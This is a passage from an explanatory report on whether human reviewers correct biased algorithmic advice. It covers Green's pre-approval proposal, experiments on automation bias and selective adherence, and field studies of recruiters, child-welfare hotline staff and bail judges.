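Green's alternative has two stages. The agency first publishes a written justification. It must show that the use is not one that society should ban outright, and that the algorithm suits the decision, which depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual judgment the decision needs:

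| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also provide evidence that they can oversee it and that they make better decisions with it. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. The model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

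The Dutch risk model would have failed in the first stage, since nobody had tested whether its indicators predicted anything.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They call the evidence mixed and cite studies in which people did find errors by automated systems. They also describe a design in which a person chooses from a short list that very probably contains the right answer, which improved accuracy on certain tasks. Green accepts that better design may help but considers it an open question how much. Even perfect reviewers would not answer the whole objection, because some systems would be unjust even if they were accurate, and correcting their errors would only make them harder to oppose.

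Another reply is that human review can be necessary but not sufficient. Lazcoz and de Hert, in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, write that human intervention will not work without wider governance, including impact assessments before a system is introduced and throughout its use. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the assumptions behind the AI Act's approach but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. The Dutch case illustrates both the need for review and its limits. A parent with a missing signature needed an official who could accept it late, and testing could not have met that need. But accepting late signatures would not have removed the citizenship indicator.

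This reply is compatible with most of what Green proposes, since Green does not want to abolish reviewers either. The TechDispatch endorses both positions. It recommends many improvements to reviewers' work, but maintains that oversight cannot repair a fundamentally flawed system, and it supports public evaluation and approval before use. The main disagreement is over whether an agency may start using a system before it has evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Green argues that it may not, at least for high-stakes decisions, and that seems right where a wrong decision can deprive a family of its income.

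The proposal also has weaknesses. A council vote can shield a bad system from criticism as much as a reviewer can, particularly if the councillors do not understand the report. The burden of proof also falls only on the algorithm, although staff who decide alone may be biased or inconsistent, as the American judges were when they sentenced from identical files. Green replies in part that rejecting an algorithm need not mean leaving existing practice unchanged. A fairer approach would hold staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together to the same standard.

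Evidence gathered before launch can also go out of date as staff get used to the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore calls for continuous assessment and warns that oversight without it could leave the people affected worse off. Green wants agencies to keep tracking overrides after launch and to check them for racial disparities.

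## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased advice

Green wants agencies to rely on human reviewers only after showing that those reviewers catch errors. Laboratory and online experiments are a fairly cheap way to get such evidence. Researchers control the advice, so they know how biased it is, and they can withhold it from some participants to see what they decide without it.

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a biased system's errors. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than the reviewer's own judgement, so reviewers lose the benefit of a fair system. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches the reviewer's existing beliefs. For example, a reviewer who distrusts immigrants might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant but question the same score for anyone else.

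Even a well-meaning reviewer struggles to tell good advice from bad when the system is usually right. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 80%, and one who never overruled it would leave accuracy at 90%.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

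The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. For five minutes, they added up sets of four numbers as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received play money worth €4.30, which an investment tripled, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had done the task and how much each had repaid.

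The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict performance. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. It was right 84.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for the generic AI. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

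In summer 2023 each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic, calculated with an explanation technique called LIME, and an overall grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

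Without an AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI's effect on gender therefore benefited men, who were at a disadvantage when the professionals decided alone.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

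This aversion did not protect women, because advice that rarely changes a decision can still alter the overall result if it always favours men. Suppose staff choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and, without advice, would pick the woman 520 times. If advice changes their minds in only 50 cases, always in the man's favour, women get 470 of the jobs, even though the staff would appear to be mostly ignoring the system.

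Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, but their results support a weaker claim. Each professional had stated preferences before choosing, and these preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups. The researchers had seen a risk that the fair AI would give people a more precise way to act on their personal bias. It did not do so, but it did not remove that bias either.

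The warning's lack of effect matters for the AI Act, which requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These reviewers knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as much as others followed a fair one. But they had a financial reason to follow it, since it was good at predicting who would perform well. Some may have noticed the bias and followed the advice anyway because choosing fairly would have cost them too much money.

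Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants make this more plausible. They put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such reviewers lack fitting intentions, which a better screen design would not supply. The participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends both, but the experiment tested neither.

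### Moderate and severe bias

Participants followed the advice much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 575 people from an online panel, without requiring hiring experience, and paid each $8.65 to screen résumés for 16 occupations. The analysis covers the 528 who provided usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

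The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They copied the average preference of three real language models to simulate moderate bias in favour of White candidates, and reversed that preference to simulate moderate bias against White candidates. In the severe bias conditions, the simulated AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose two White candidates and one other, based on 1,526 rounds.

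| AI's advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the others | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the others | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured White candidates about 74% and 77% of the time for the two kinds of job, and participants' choices did not differ significantly from those rates. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it slightly but still followed most of it.

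The advice probably had more influence because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants had little else to separate them and could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment is good evidence that biased advice can decide the choice between closely matched candidates, which is a common choice when many qualified people apply for one job. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation.

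This may partly explain why the European professionals followed their AI so much less. Their applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had just written down which characteristics they cared about. They also knew what kind of AI they had, whereas the American participants had to notice the bias for themselves. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

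Wilson and colleagues tested whether taking an implicit association test before screening résumés weakened the effect. Half the participants took the test before screening and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took it first tended to make less stereotypical choices, selecting Black candidates for well-paid jobs up to 13% more often, but none of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. The test may be worth trying for employers, but these results do not establish it as a safeguard.

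A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, severely biased advice against White candidates still made them about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates for well-paid jobs. People who considered the advice unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched familiar stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. When the AI reversed the stereotype, their choices moved by 49 points on average. They may have recognised only the familiar pattern as prejudice. Training reviewers to look only for familiar prejudice could leave them open to a particular model's less obvious biases.

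Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop are inadequate because people cannot adequately identify and correct such bias. Its results support this for reviewers who see a few résumés at a time. Each participant completed only four rounds, and the bias was hard to see in a single round, as it was in the hiring example where 24 women were missing from a list.

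### Following a score more closely for some people

Advice that is equally good for two groups can also lead to unequal decisions if reviewers respond to it differently for each group. Green and Chen (2019) found signs of this in *Disparate Interactions*, an experiment with 554 online workers in the United States. Each worker estimated how likely 25 real defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial if released. All of the workers saw each defendant's race, and some also saw a risk score based on age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race.

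Participants earned up to $2 extra for good estimates, according to the formula:

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% for someone who did not break them therefore earns 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. A false positive here is a high-risk estimate for someone who did not break the terms.

| Who estimates | Average reward | False positive rate |
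|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who see the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. The more confident participants did worse, and people's ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been on the defendants they saw.

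To see how strongly the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) ÷ (score − estimate without score)

If people who don't see the risk score estimate a 30% risk, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 37%, the score's influence is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. When the score was lower than the estimate people made without it, its influence was almost the same for Black and White defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for White defendants (0.54).

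The difference was small. Higher scores raised the estimates by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for White defendants, and the gap was not statistically significant in an analysis that averaged the estimates for each defendant. Even a small gap could matter to someone close to a court's threshold for release.

Participants also raised their estimate above the score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of cases with White ones. Once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics, race was no longer significantly associated with these increases. People were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. A reviewer can therefore widen a racial gap by counting the same facts twice, even without considering race. Telling reviewers what a score already includes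 might help, though this experiment did not test that.

Later experiments tested how people make decisions, not just how they estimate risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) were concerned that a risk score might make people care more about reducing risk and less about other aims. They found that such scores can change how people decide. A judge has to weigh a defendant's liberty as well as the danger of release, so a more accurate estimate of risk could still lead to a worse decision.

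*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also studies biased AI advice, using parole decisions, and reports a benefit from explanations about fairness. The experimenters measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. High agreement does not by itself show automation bias, because someone who checks good advice thoroughly will also agree with it most of the time.

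### Advice that confirms a belief

Green and Chen's participants responded more strongly to unfavourable predictions about Black defendants, which resembles selective adherence. Other researchers tested for this directly by asking people to judge teachers after seeing a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to defer to an algorithm than to a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

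Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report in *'Just like I thought'* that Dutch police officers in a mock predictive policing task followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Relying on intuition could protect the public when an experienced officer rejects a bad recommendation, but it also means that a fair system will have trouble changing the mind of an officer whose intuition is prejudiced.

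To establish selective adherence, researchers have to show that advice changes decisions more when it fits a reviewer's beliefs, which requires a comparison with decisions made without advice. Otherwise, they could mistake simple agreement for selective adherence. A recruiter who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that recommends men, even if the recruiter never looks at its advice. The Joint Research Centre experiment included this comparison, and participants' preferences influenced their decisions no more with an AI than without one.

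### Hiding a protected trait can backfire

Many developers try to make advice fair by leaving out protected traits such as gender. If the model decides alone and no other feature is a proxy for gender, this guarantees that two people who differ only in gender get the same result. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove that leaving out gender can instead increase gender disparities when a person makes the final decision.

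In their model, a reviewer knows each applicant's group and believes that the groups differ by more than they really do. The system can show either one average for both groups or a separate average for each. A single average corrects the reviewer's view of applicants in general, but contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the mistaken belief survives. Separate averages correct it. In the simplest version of the model, the gap in the reviewer's decisions is then:

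final gap = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap

Here w is the weight the reviewer gives to the system's data, and it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Suppose a reviewer believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a test, the true gap is 2 points, and w is 0.75. The final gap is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 points.

| Who decides | Gender hidden from the model | Gender included |
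|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Reviewer who sees the model's output | 10 points | 4 points |

The result assumes that the reviewer is mistaken but willing to learn, so it does not cover someone who simply prefers men or whose beliefs no data could change. It also assumes sound data. If officials have investigated one nationality far more than others, separate averages could present the effects of that policy as facts about people. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for putting citizenship back into a benefits model, which the law may prohibit anyway.

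In an experiment by Gillis and colleagues, 1,241 online participants guessed how well people had done on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. The women had actually done better than the men. Participants on the whole rated women lower than men when the average combined both genders, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when men and women had separate averages.

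The researchers call these results preliminary, and a second comparison complicates them. When the men and women had similar ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally. Participants who saw separate averages rated women higher, which brought their guesses closer to the true scores but widened the gap between the sexes. The original underestimate seems to have come from misunderstanding how education relates to performance for men and women, not from thinking less of a woman than of a similar man. The experiment therefore supports the general point that hiding gender from a model does not make a reviewer's decisions neutral, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem's particular mechanism.

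### Advisers that argue

A language model can supply several paragraphs of argument, whereas older systems supplied only a score. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but with every model except one, a non-trivial number of people changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

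An average improvement can hide a lot of this harm. In 1,000 cases, a rise from 457 correct answers to 575 could mean that people corrected 118 mistakes and made no new ones, or that they corrected 200 and made 82 new ones. A bank that tests such a system should count both corrections and new mistakes for each group of applicants.

The participants' reasons suggest that the analysis did harm by emphasising one striking detail or making a bad outcome vivid, which led some of them to change their answer. The task did not concern discrimination, but a benefits official might similarly refuse a valid claim after reading three sentences about the danger of fraud.

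People's opinion of an adviser does not reliably predict whether they follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. To measure how much reviewers depend on a system, an employer should therefore compare their decisions with and without it. A questionnaire about trust could overstate that dependence, or understate it, since Wilson and colleagues' participants followed advice that they had rated as poor.

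### When reviewers help and when they harm

Whether reviewers helped in these experiments depends on whether they are compared with the AI alone or with people working without it. For well-paid jobs in the résumé experiment, participants reduced severe bias from 100% to 90%, which was slightly better than the AI alone but far worse than people without it. The European professionals followed the generic AI so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, but they treated women worse than colleagues without an AI did. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a field study of recruiters, human review also moved a biased system's results part of the way towards equal treatment.

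A reviewer therefore seems most likely to help when the system is badly biased and the reviewer's own judgement is better. When the system is accurate, reviewers who rely on their own judgement make decisions worse, as Green and Chen's participants did when they raised the false positive rate from 10.1% for the score alone to 14.8%. An organisation that does not know how biased its system or its staff are cannot tell whether review will help or harm. It also cannot rely on reviewers to judge the system, given how badly Green and Chen's participants assessed the score.

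These were short tasks with small stakes. A wrong estimate cost Green and Chen's participants a few cents and had no effect on whether anyone went to prison. Participants in the résumé experiment had no colleagues to consult and would never meet the person they chose. Real responsibility might make people more careful, but a real official may also face a savings target, a backlog and a thousand similar files a year. A 25-minute experiment cannot reproduce those pressures.

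A more serious limit, at least for the Joint Research Centre experiment, is that reviewers and the AI had the same information. The professionals could not telephone an applicant or ask for a missing document, although they told the researchers that they contributed most by judging a person's particular situation. Such an experiment is a fair test of whether people notice and resist biased advice, but it cannot measure how often reviewers would have protected Dutch parents whose only mistake was a missing signature.

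An employer can close some of this gap by running the experiment on its own staff. It could give them invented files in their normal software, with no advice on some, balanced advice on others and deliberately biased advice on the rest, and let them make their usual enquiries. This would take a few days' work, and comparing decisions across the three sets of files would show how much bias these reviewers fail to correct.

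## What reviewers do in courts, welfare offices and recruitment

People who review a system's advice at work have colleagues and backlogs, and some can make phone calls. Field studies include these conditions, which the experiments left out. But in field studies, researchers can rarely choose which cases get the advice, so it is often harder to tell what difference a reviewer made.

### Recruiters in Denmark

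Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023 an AI system has given them a list of 100 candidates before they start searching, and they can use or ignore it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and calculated the selection ratio of women to men. To represent the AI alone, they took as many of its top candidates as the recruiter contacted for the same vacancy.

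| Who chose the candidates | Selection ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Their choices from the list | 0.791 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list improved gender balance mostly afterwards, when they searched the database themselves. The candidates they chose from the list were slightly less balanced by gender than the candidates chosen by recruiters who never looked at it. On these figures, a recruiter who could only accept or reject the AI's suggestions might have done no better for women than one without any AI.

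The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 is weak evidence that the AI helped, because recruiters chose whether to use it for each vacancy, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters used its list, which implies about 0.68 on the others. So the two sets of vacancies probably differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted.

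The paper also misreports this difference as 0.063 and calls it statistically significant, but 0.854 minus 0.813 is 0.041. The 0.063 figure is the difference between the later searches (0.876) and recruiters who ignored the list (0.813). It is unclear whether the smaller difference is also statistically significant. The firmer result is that recruiters raised the ratio from the AI's 0.710 to 0.854 on the same vacancies.

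Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, so the recruiters had little opportunity to favour men deliberately. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment did know each applicant's gender. An employer whose staff see names and photos cannot assume it would get the same results as Jobindex.

The ratios compare the chosen candidates with everyone whose CV was online, without matching them on qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, would lower the ratio even if every recruiter was fair. But occupation does not explain the whole gap, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 74 of 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 1.39, in women's favour, in executive management.

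Closer attention was associated with more balanced choices. Among recruiters who ignored the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates in their search results and 0.813 for those they contacted. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, though the researchers did not test this. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

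### Child protection in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child protection hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the risk that a child will have to leave home within two years. A caseworker makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. The highest scores trigger a "mandatory" investigation, which supervisors can override if they document the reasons.

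Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's decisions was 9 points. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, published corrected figures:

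| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff removed more than half of the gap that the score alone would have produced. The size of this effect depends on the researchers' chosen threshold of 15, which gives one of the largest gaps. In the corrected data, staff investigated 47% of Black and White children combined, and applying this threshold would have raised that to 59%. But a much stricter rule, under which staff investigated only the children with mandatory flags, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

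Compared with staff before the tool, the improvement almost disappears, with a drop of only 7.8 points to 7.1. In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) attributes a larger benefit to the tool. The study covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. The overall gap later widened, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports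 lasted.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so they are not neutral evaluators. Their study compares periods before and after its introduction, so other changes in the county may have affected the results. Still, the two sets of findings are compatible, because staff can correct scores that give too much weight to a family's past, and the scores can alert them to high-risk White families they would otherwise have overlooked.

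Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff to find out why they disagreed with the score. Staff complained that it did not properly reflect the new allegation and that it rose with a family's use of public services. One family had a score of 20 after a long history with the county, including more than 50 uses of behavioural health services, but the caseworker saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Some staff also considered that people may report Black families too readily. The interviews took place in 2021, so they offer a plausible but unproven explanation for decisions made from 2016 to 2018.

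### When the score was wrong

For more than a year, a technical fault entered zeros in the Allegheny model in place of information about families, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones.

Staff compensated well for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited the families with underestimated scores in this range, they accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the others.

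Staff were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those that should not have had one. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of reports overall. But the small difference between 66% and 57% suggests that staff investigated many families because of a software fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that being able to open the underlying records, which held the correct information, helped staff notice bad scores. Staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and new recruits may find bad scores harder to notice. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it.

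### A randomised trial with social workers

The best evidence that reviewers can work well with a model comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look up a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. They looked it up in at least 73% of these decisions.

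Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. Most studies can only check decisions against the agency's own later actions, such as removing a child. Hospital records are a more independent measure of whether the decisions protected children.

The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not do so by investigating high-scoring children more often. Their meeting notes suggest that the score led them to discuss family structure and recent changes more. Grimon and Mills think that, with the score, the teams did not have to search through a family's history and had more time for the new allegation. The social workers could also consider whether an investigation would help, which a model trained to predict removal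 from home does not estimate.

The results on race are promising but less certain. When teams had the score, they investigated low-risk Black children less often, at a rate close to that for other low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the claim that people and the algorithm together outperform the algorithm alone rests on simulations.

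### Judges and risk scores

Reviewing research on criminal justice in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes and told them the scores were supposed to reduce the prison population. Judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety. An earlier version of the paper (2019) reported that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was White.

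Judges would not necessarily have made fairer decisions by following the algorithm's recommendations. In simulations by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities, and its main effect would have been to imprison relatively more people under 23. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but many judges also consider youth a reason for mercy. Judges who are more lenient towards young defendants than the algorithm recommends may therefore be pursuing an aim that it leaves out.

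Albright (2023) found that Kentucky's bail judges also applied lenient recommendations unequally, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores. The gap can widen even if both groups benefit. Suppose judges would have released 55 of 100 low-risk White defendants and 50 of 100 low-risk Black defendants without payment. If a recommendation to release all of them raises the numbers to 80 and 70, the gap doubles from 5 points to 10.

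Part of the gap came from differences between judges. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, judges in counties with larger White populations followed the recommendations more often. A racial gap can therefore grow across a state even if each judge treats Black and White defendants alike. But judges also overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

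The recommendations increased the use of lenient bail in close decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that they reduced judges' liability for mistakes, because a judge could point to the official advice if someone they released committed a crime.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, gave one judge a recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings. It came from a formula that combined three risk scores, based on criminal history and age, with local policy. The judge could release the defendant on a promise to return or require a cash payment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 decisions:

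| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the formula | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the formula | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

As with rejected job applicants, nobody can observe what a person who had to pay bail would have done if released on a promise. Researchers can still calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates, without knowing either rate, because random assignment should give both groups the same share of people who would behave well on such a release. Suppose 60% of all defendants in one group are released on a promise and behave well, but only 55% in the other. The share of defendants who had to pay cash bail unnecessarily must then be 5 percentage points higher in the second group.

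The recommendation left the judge's error rate unchanged. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge at identifying people who would miss court or commit a violent crime. It would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, many of them unnecessarily. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences, but found signs that the recommendation made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which widened an existing gap.

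In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges in another US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

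These findings are compatible. The Dane County study compared one judge with a harsh formula, and a judge can easily improve on a formula that recommends cash bail for too many people. Angelova and colleagues studied many judges and a different algorithm. Neither result shows how a judge elsewhere would perform, but the second is a good reason to check overrides judge by judge, because an average would hide the few judges who improve on the algorithm.

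### What an override rate can show

Some reviewers hardly ever override the algorithm. In Polish job centres that used one to sort unemployed people into three categories, advisers reportedly changed its choice in 0.58% of cases. They were probably approving its choices routinely, because they had heavy workloads and their managers discouraged overrides, though the low rate alone does not prove this.

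The same override rate can reflect excellent or useless review, depending on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose advisers override 58 of 10,000 results. If the algorithm made 60 mistakes, they may have caught nearly all of them, but if it made 1,500, they caught fewer than 4%.

Reviewers can also agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. The Dane County judge made the same decision as the formula in almost 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation, and in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, a rise of just 5.6 points. The 75.5% figure alone could therefore exaggerate how much the judge deferred to the recommendation.

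A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either, as the judges who did worse than the algorithm show. Comparing how often reviewers override good and bad advice is more informative. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures, Allegheny staff overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, so they could recognise mistaken flags to some extent, but not reliably. A job centre could run the same test by having experienced advisers reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's category.

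Counts of overrides need a clear definition. Cheng and colleagues, who used different data and a longer period, reported that Allegheny supervisors overrode 21% of mandatory flags, well below the 34% cited above.

### Consistency between reviewers

Most of these studies examined accuracy or discrimination, and they offer less evidence on consistency. That evidence also comes from different reviewers handling different cases, whereas the American judges in the sentencing research worked from identical files.

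At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, perhaps because the recruiters all used the same search engine. The remaining 97.3% was between vacancies handled by the same recruiter. That could reflect real differences between jobs, but some of it could also come from recruiters being inconsistent from one day to the next.

In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap in investigations for each of 29 members of staff. After the county introduced the tool, the gaps varied less and fewer staff had very large gaps. This suggests that the score, or the default of investigating calls with the highest scores, led staff to make more similar decisions. But the study included staff who had handled as few as 20 calls in each period. With ten Black and ten White families, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily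 arise by chance, so part of the change may be noise.

Reviewers who see the same score can make different decisions. In the study of experienced and newer hotline staff, senior workers were far more likely than newer ones to order an investigation at the same score, even after the researchers adjusted for other features of the case. A family's chance of being investigated therefore depended partly on who read the report. Albright found that judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

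Making reviewers more consistent does not always improve their decisions. If all the newer staff follow a faulty score, they will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. The senior workers' disagreement is useful if it comes from knowledge that isn't reflected in the score, and harmful if it comes from habit. An agency can find out which by comparing outcomes for the families they disagreed about.

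### Why reviewers helped in some places

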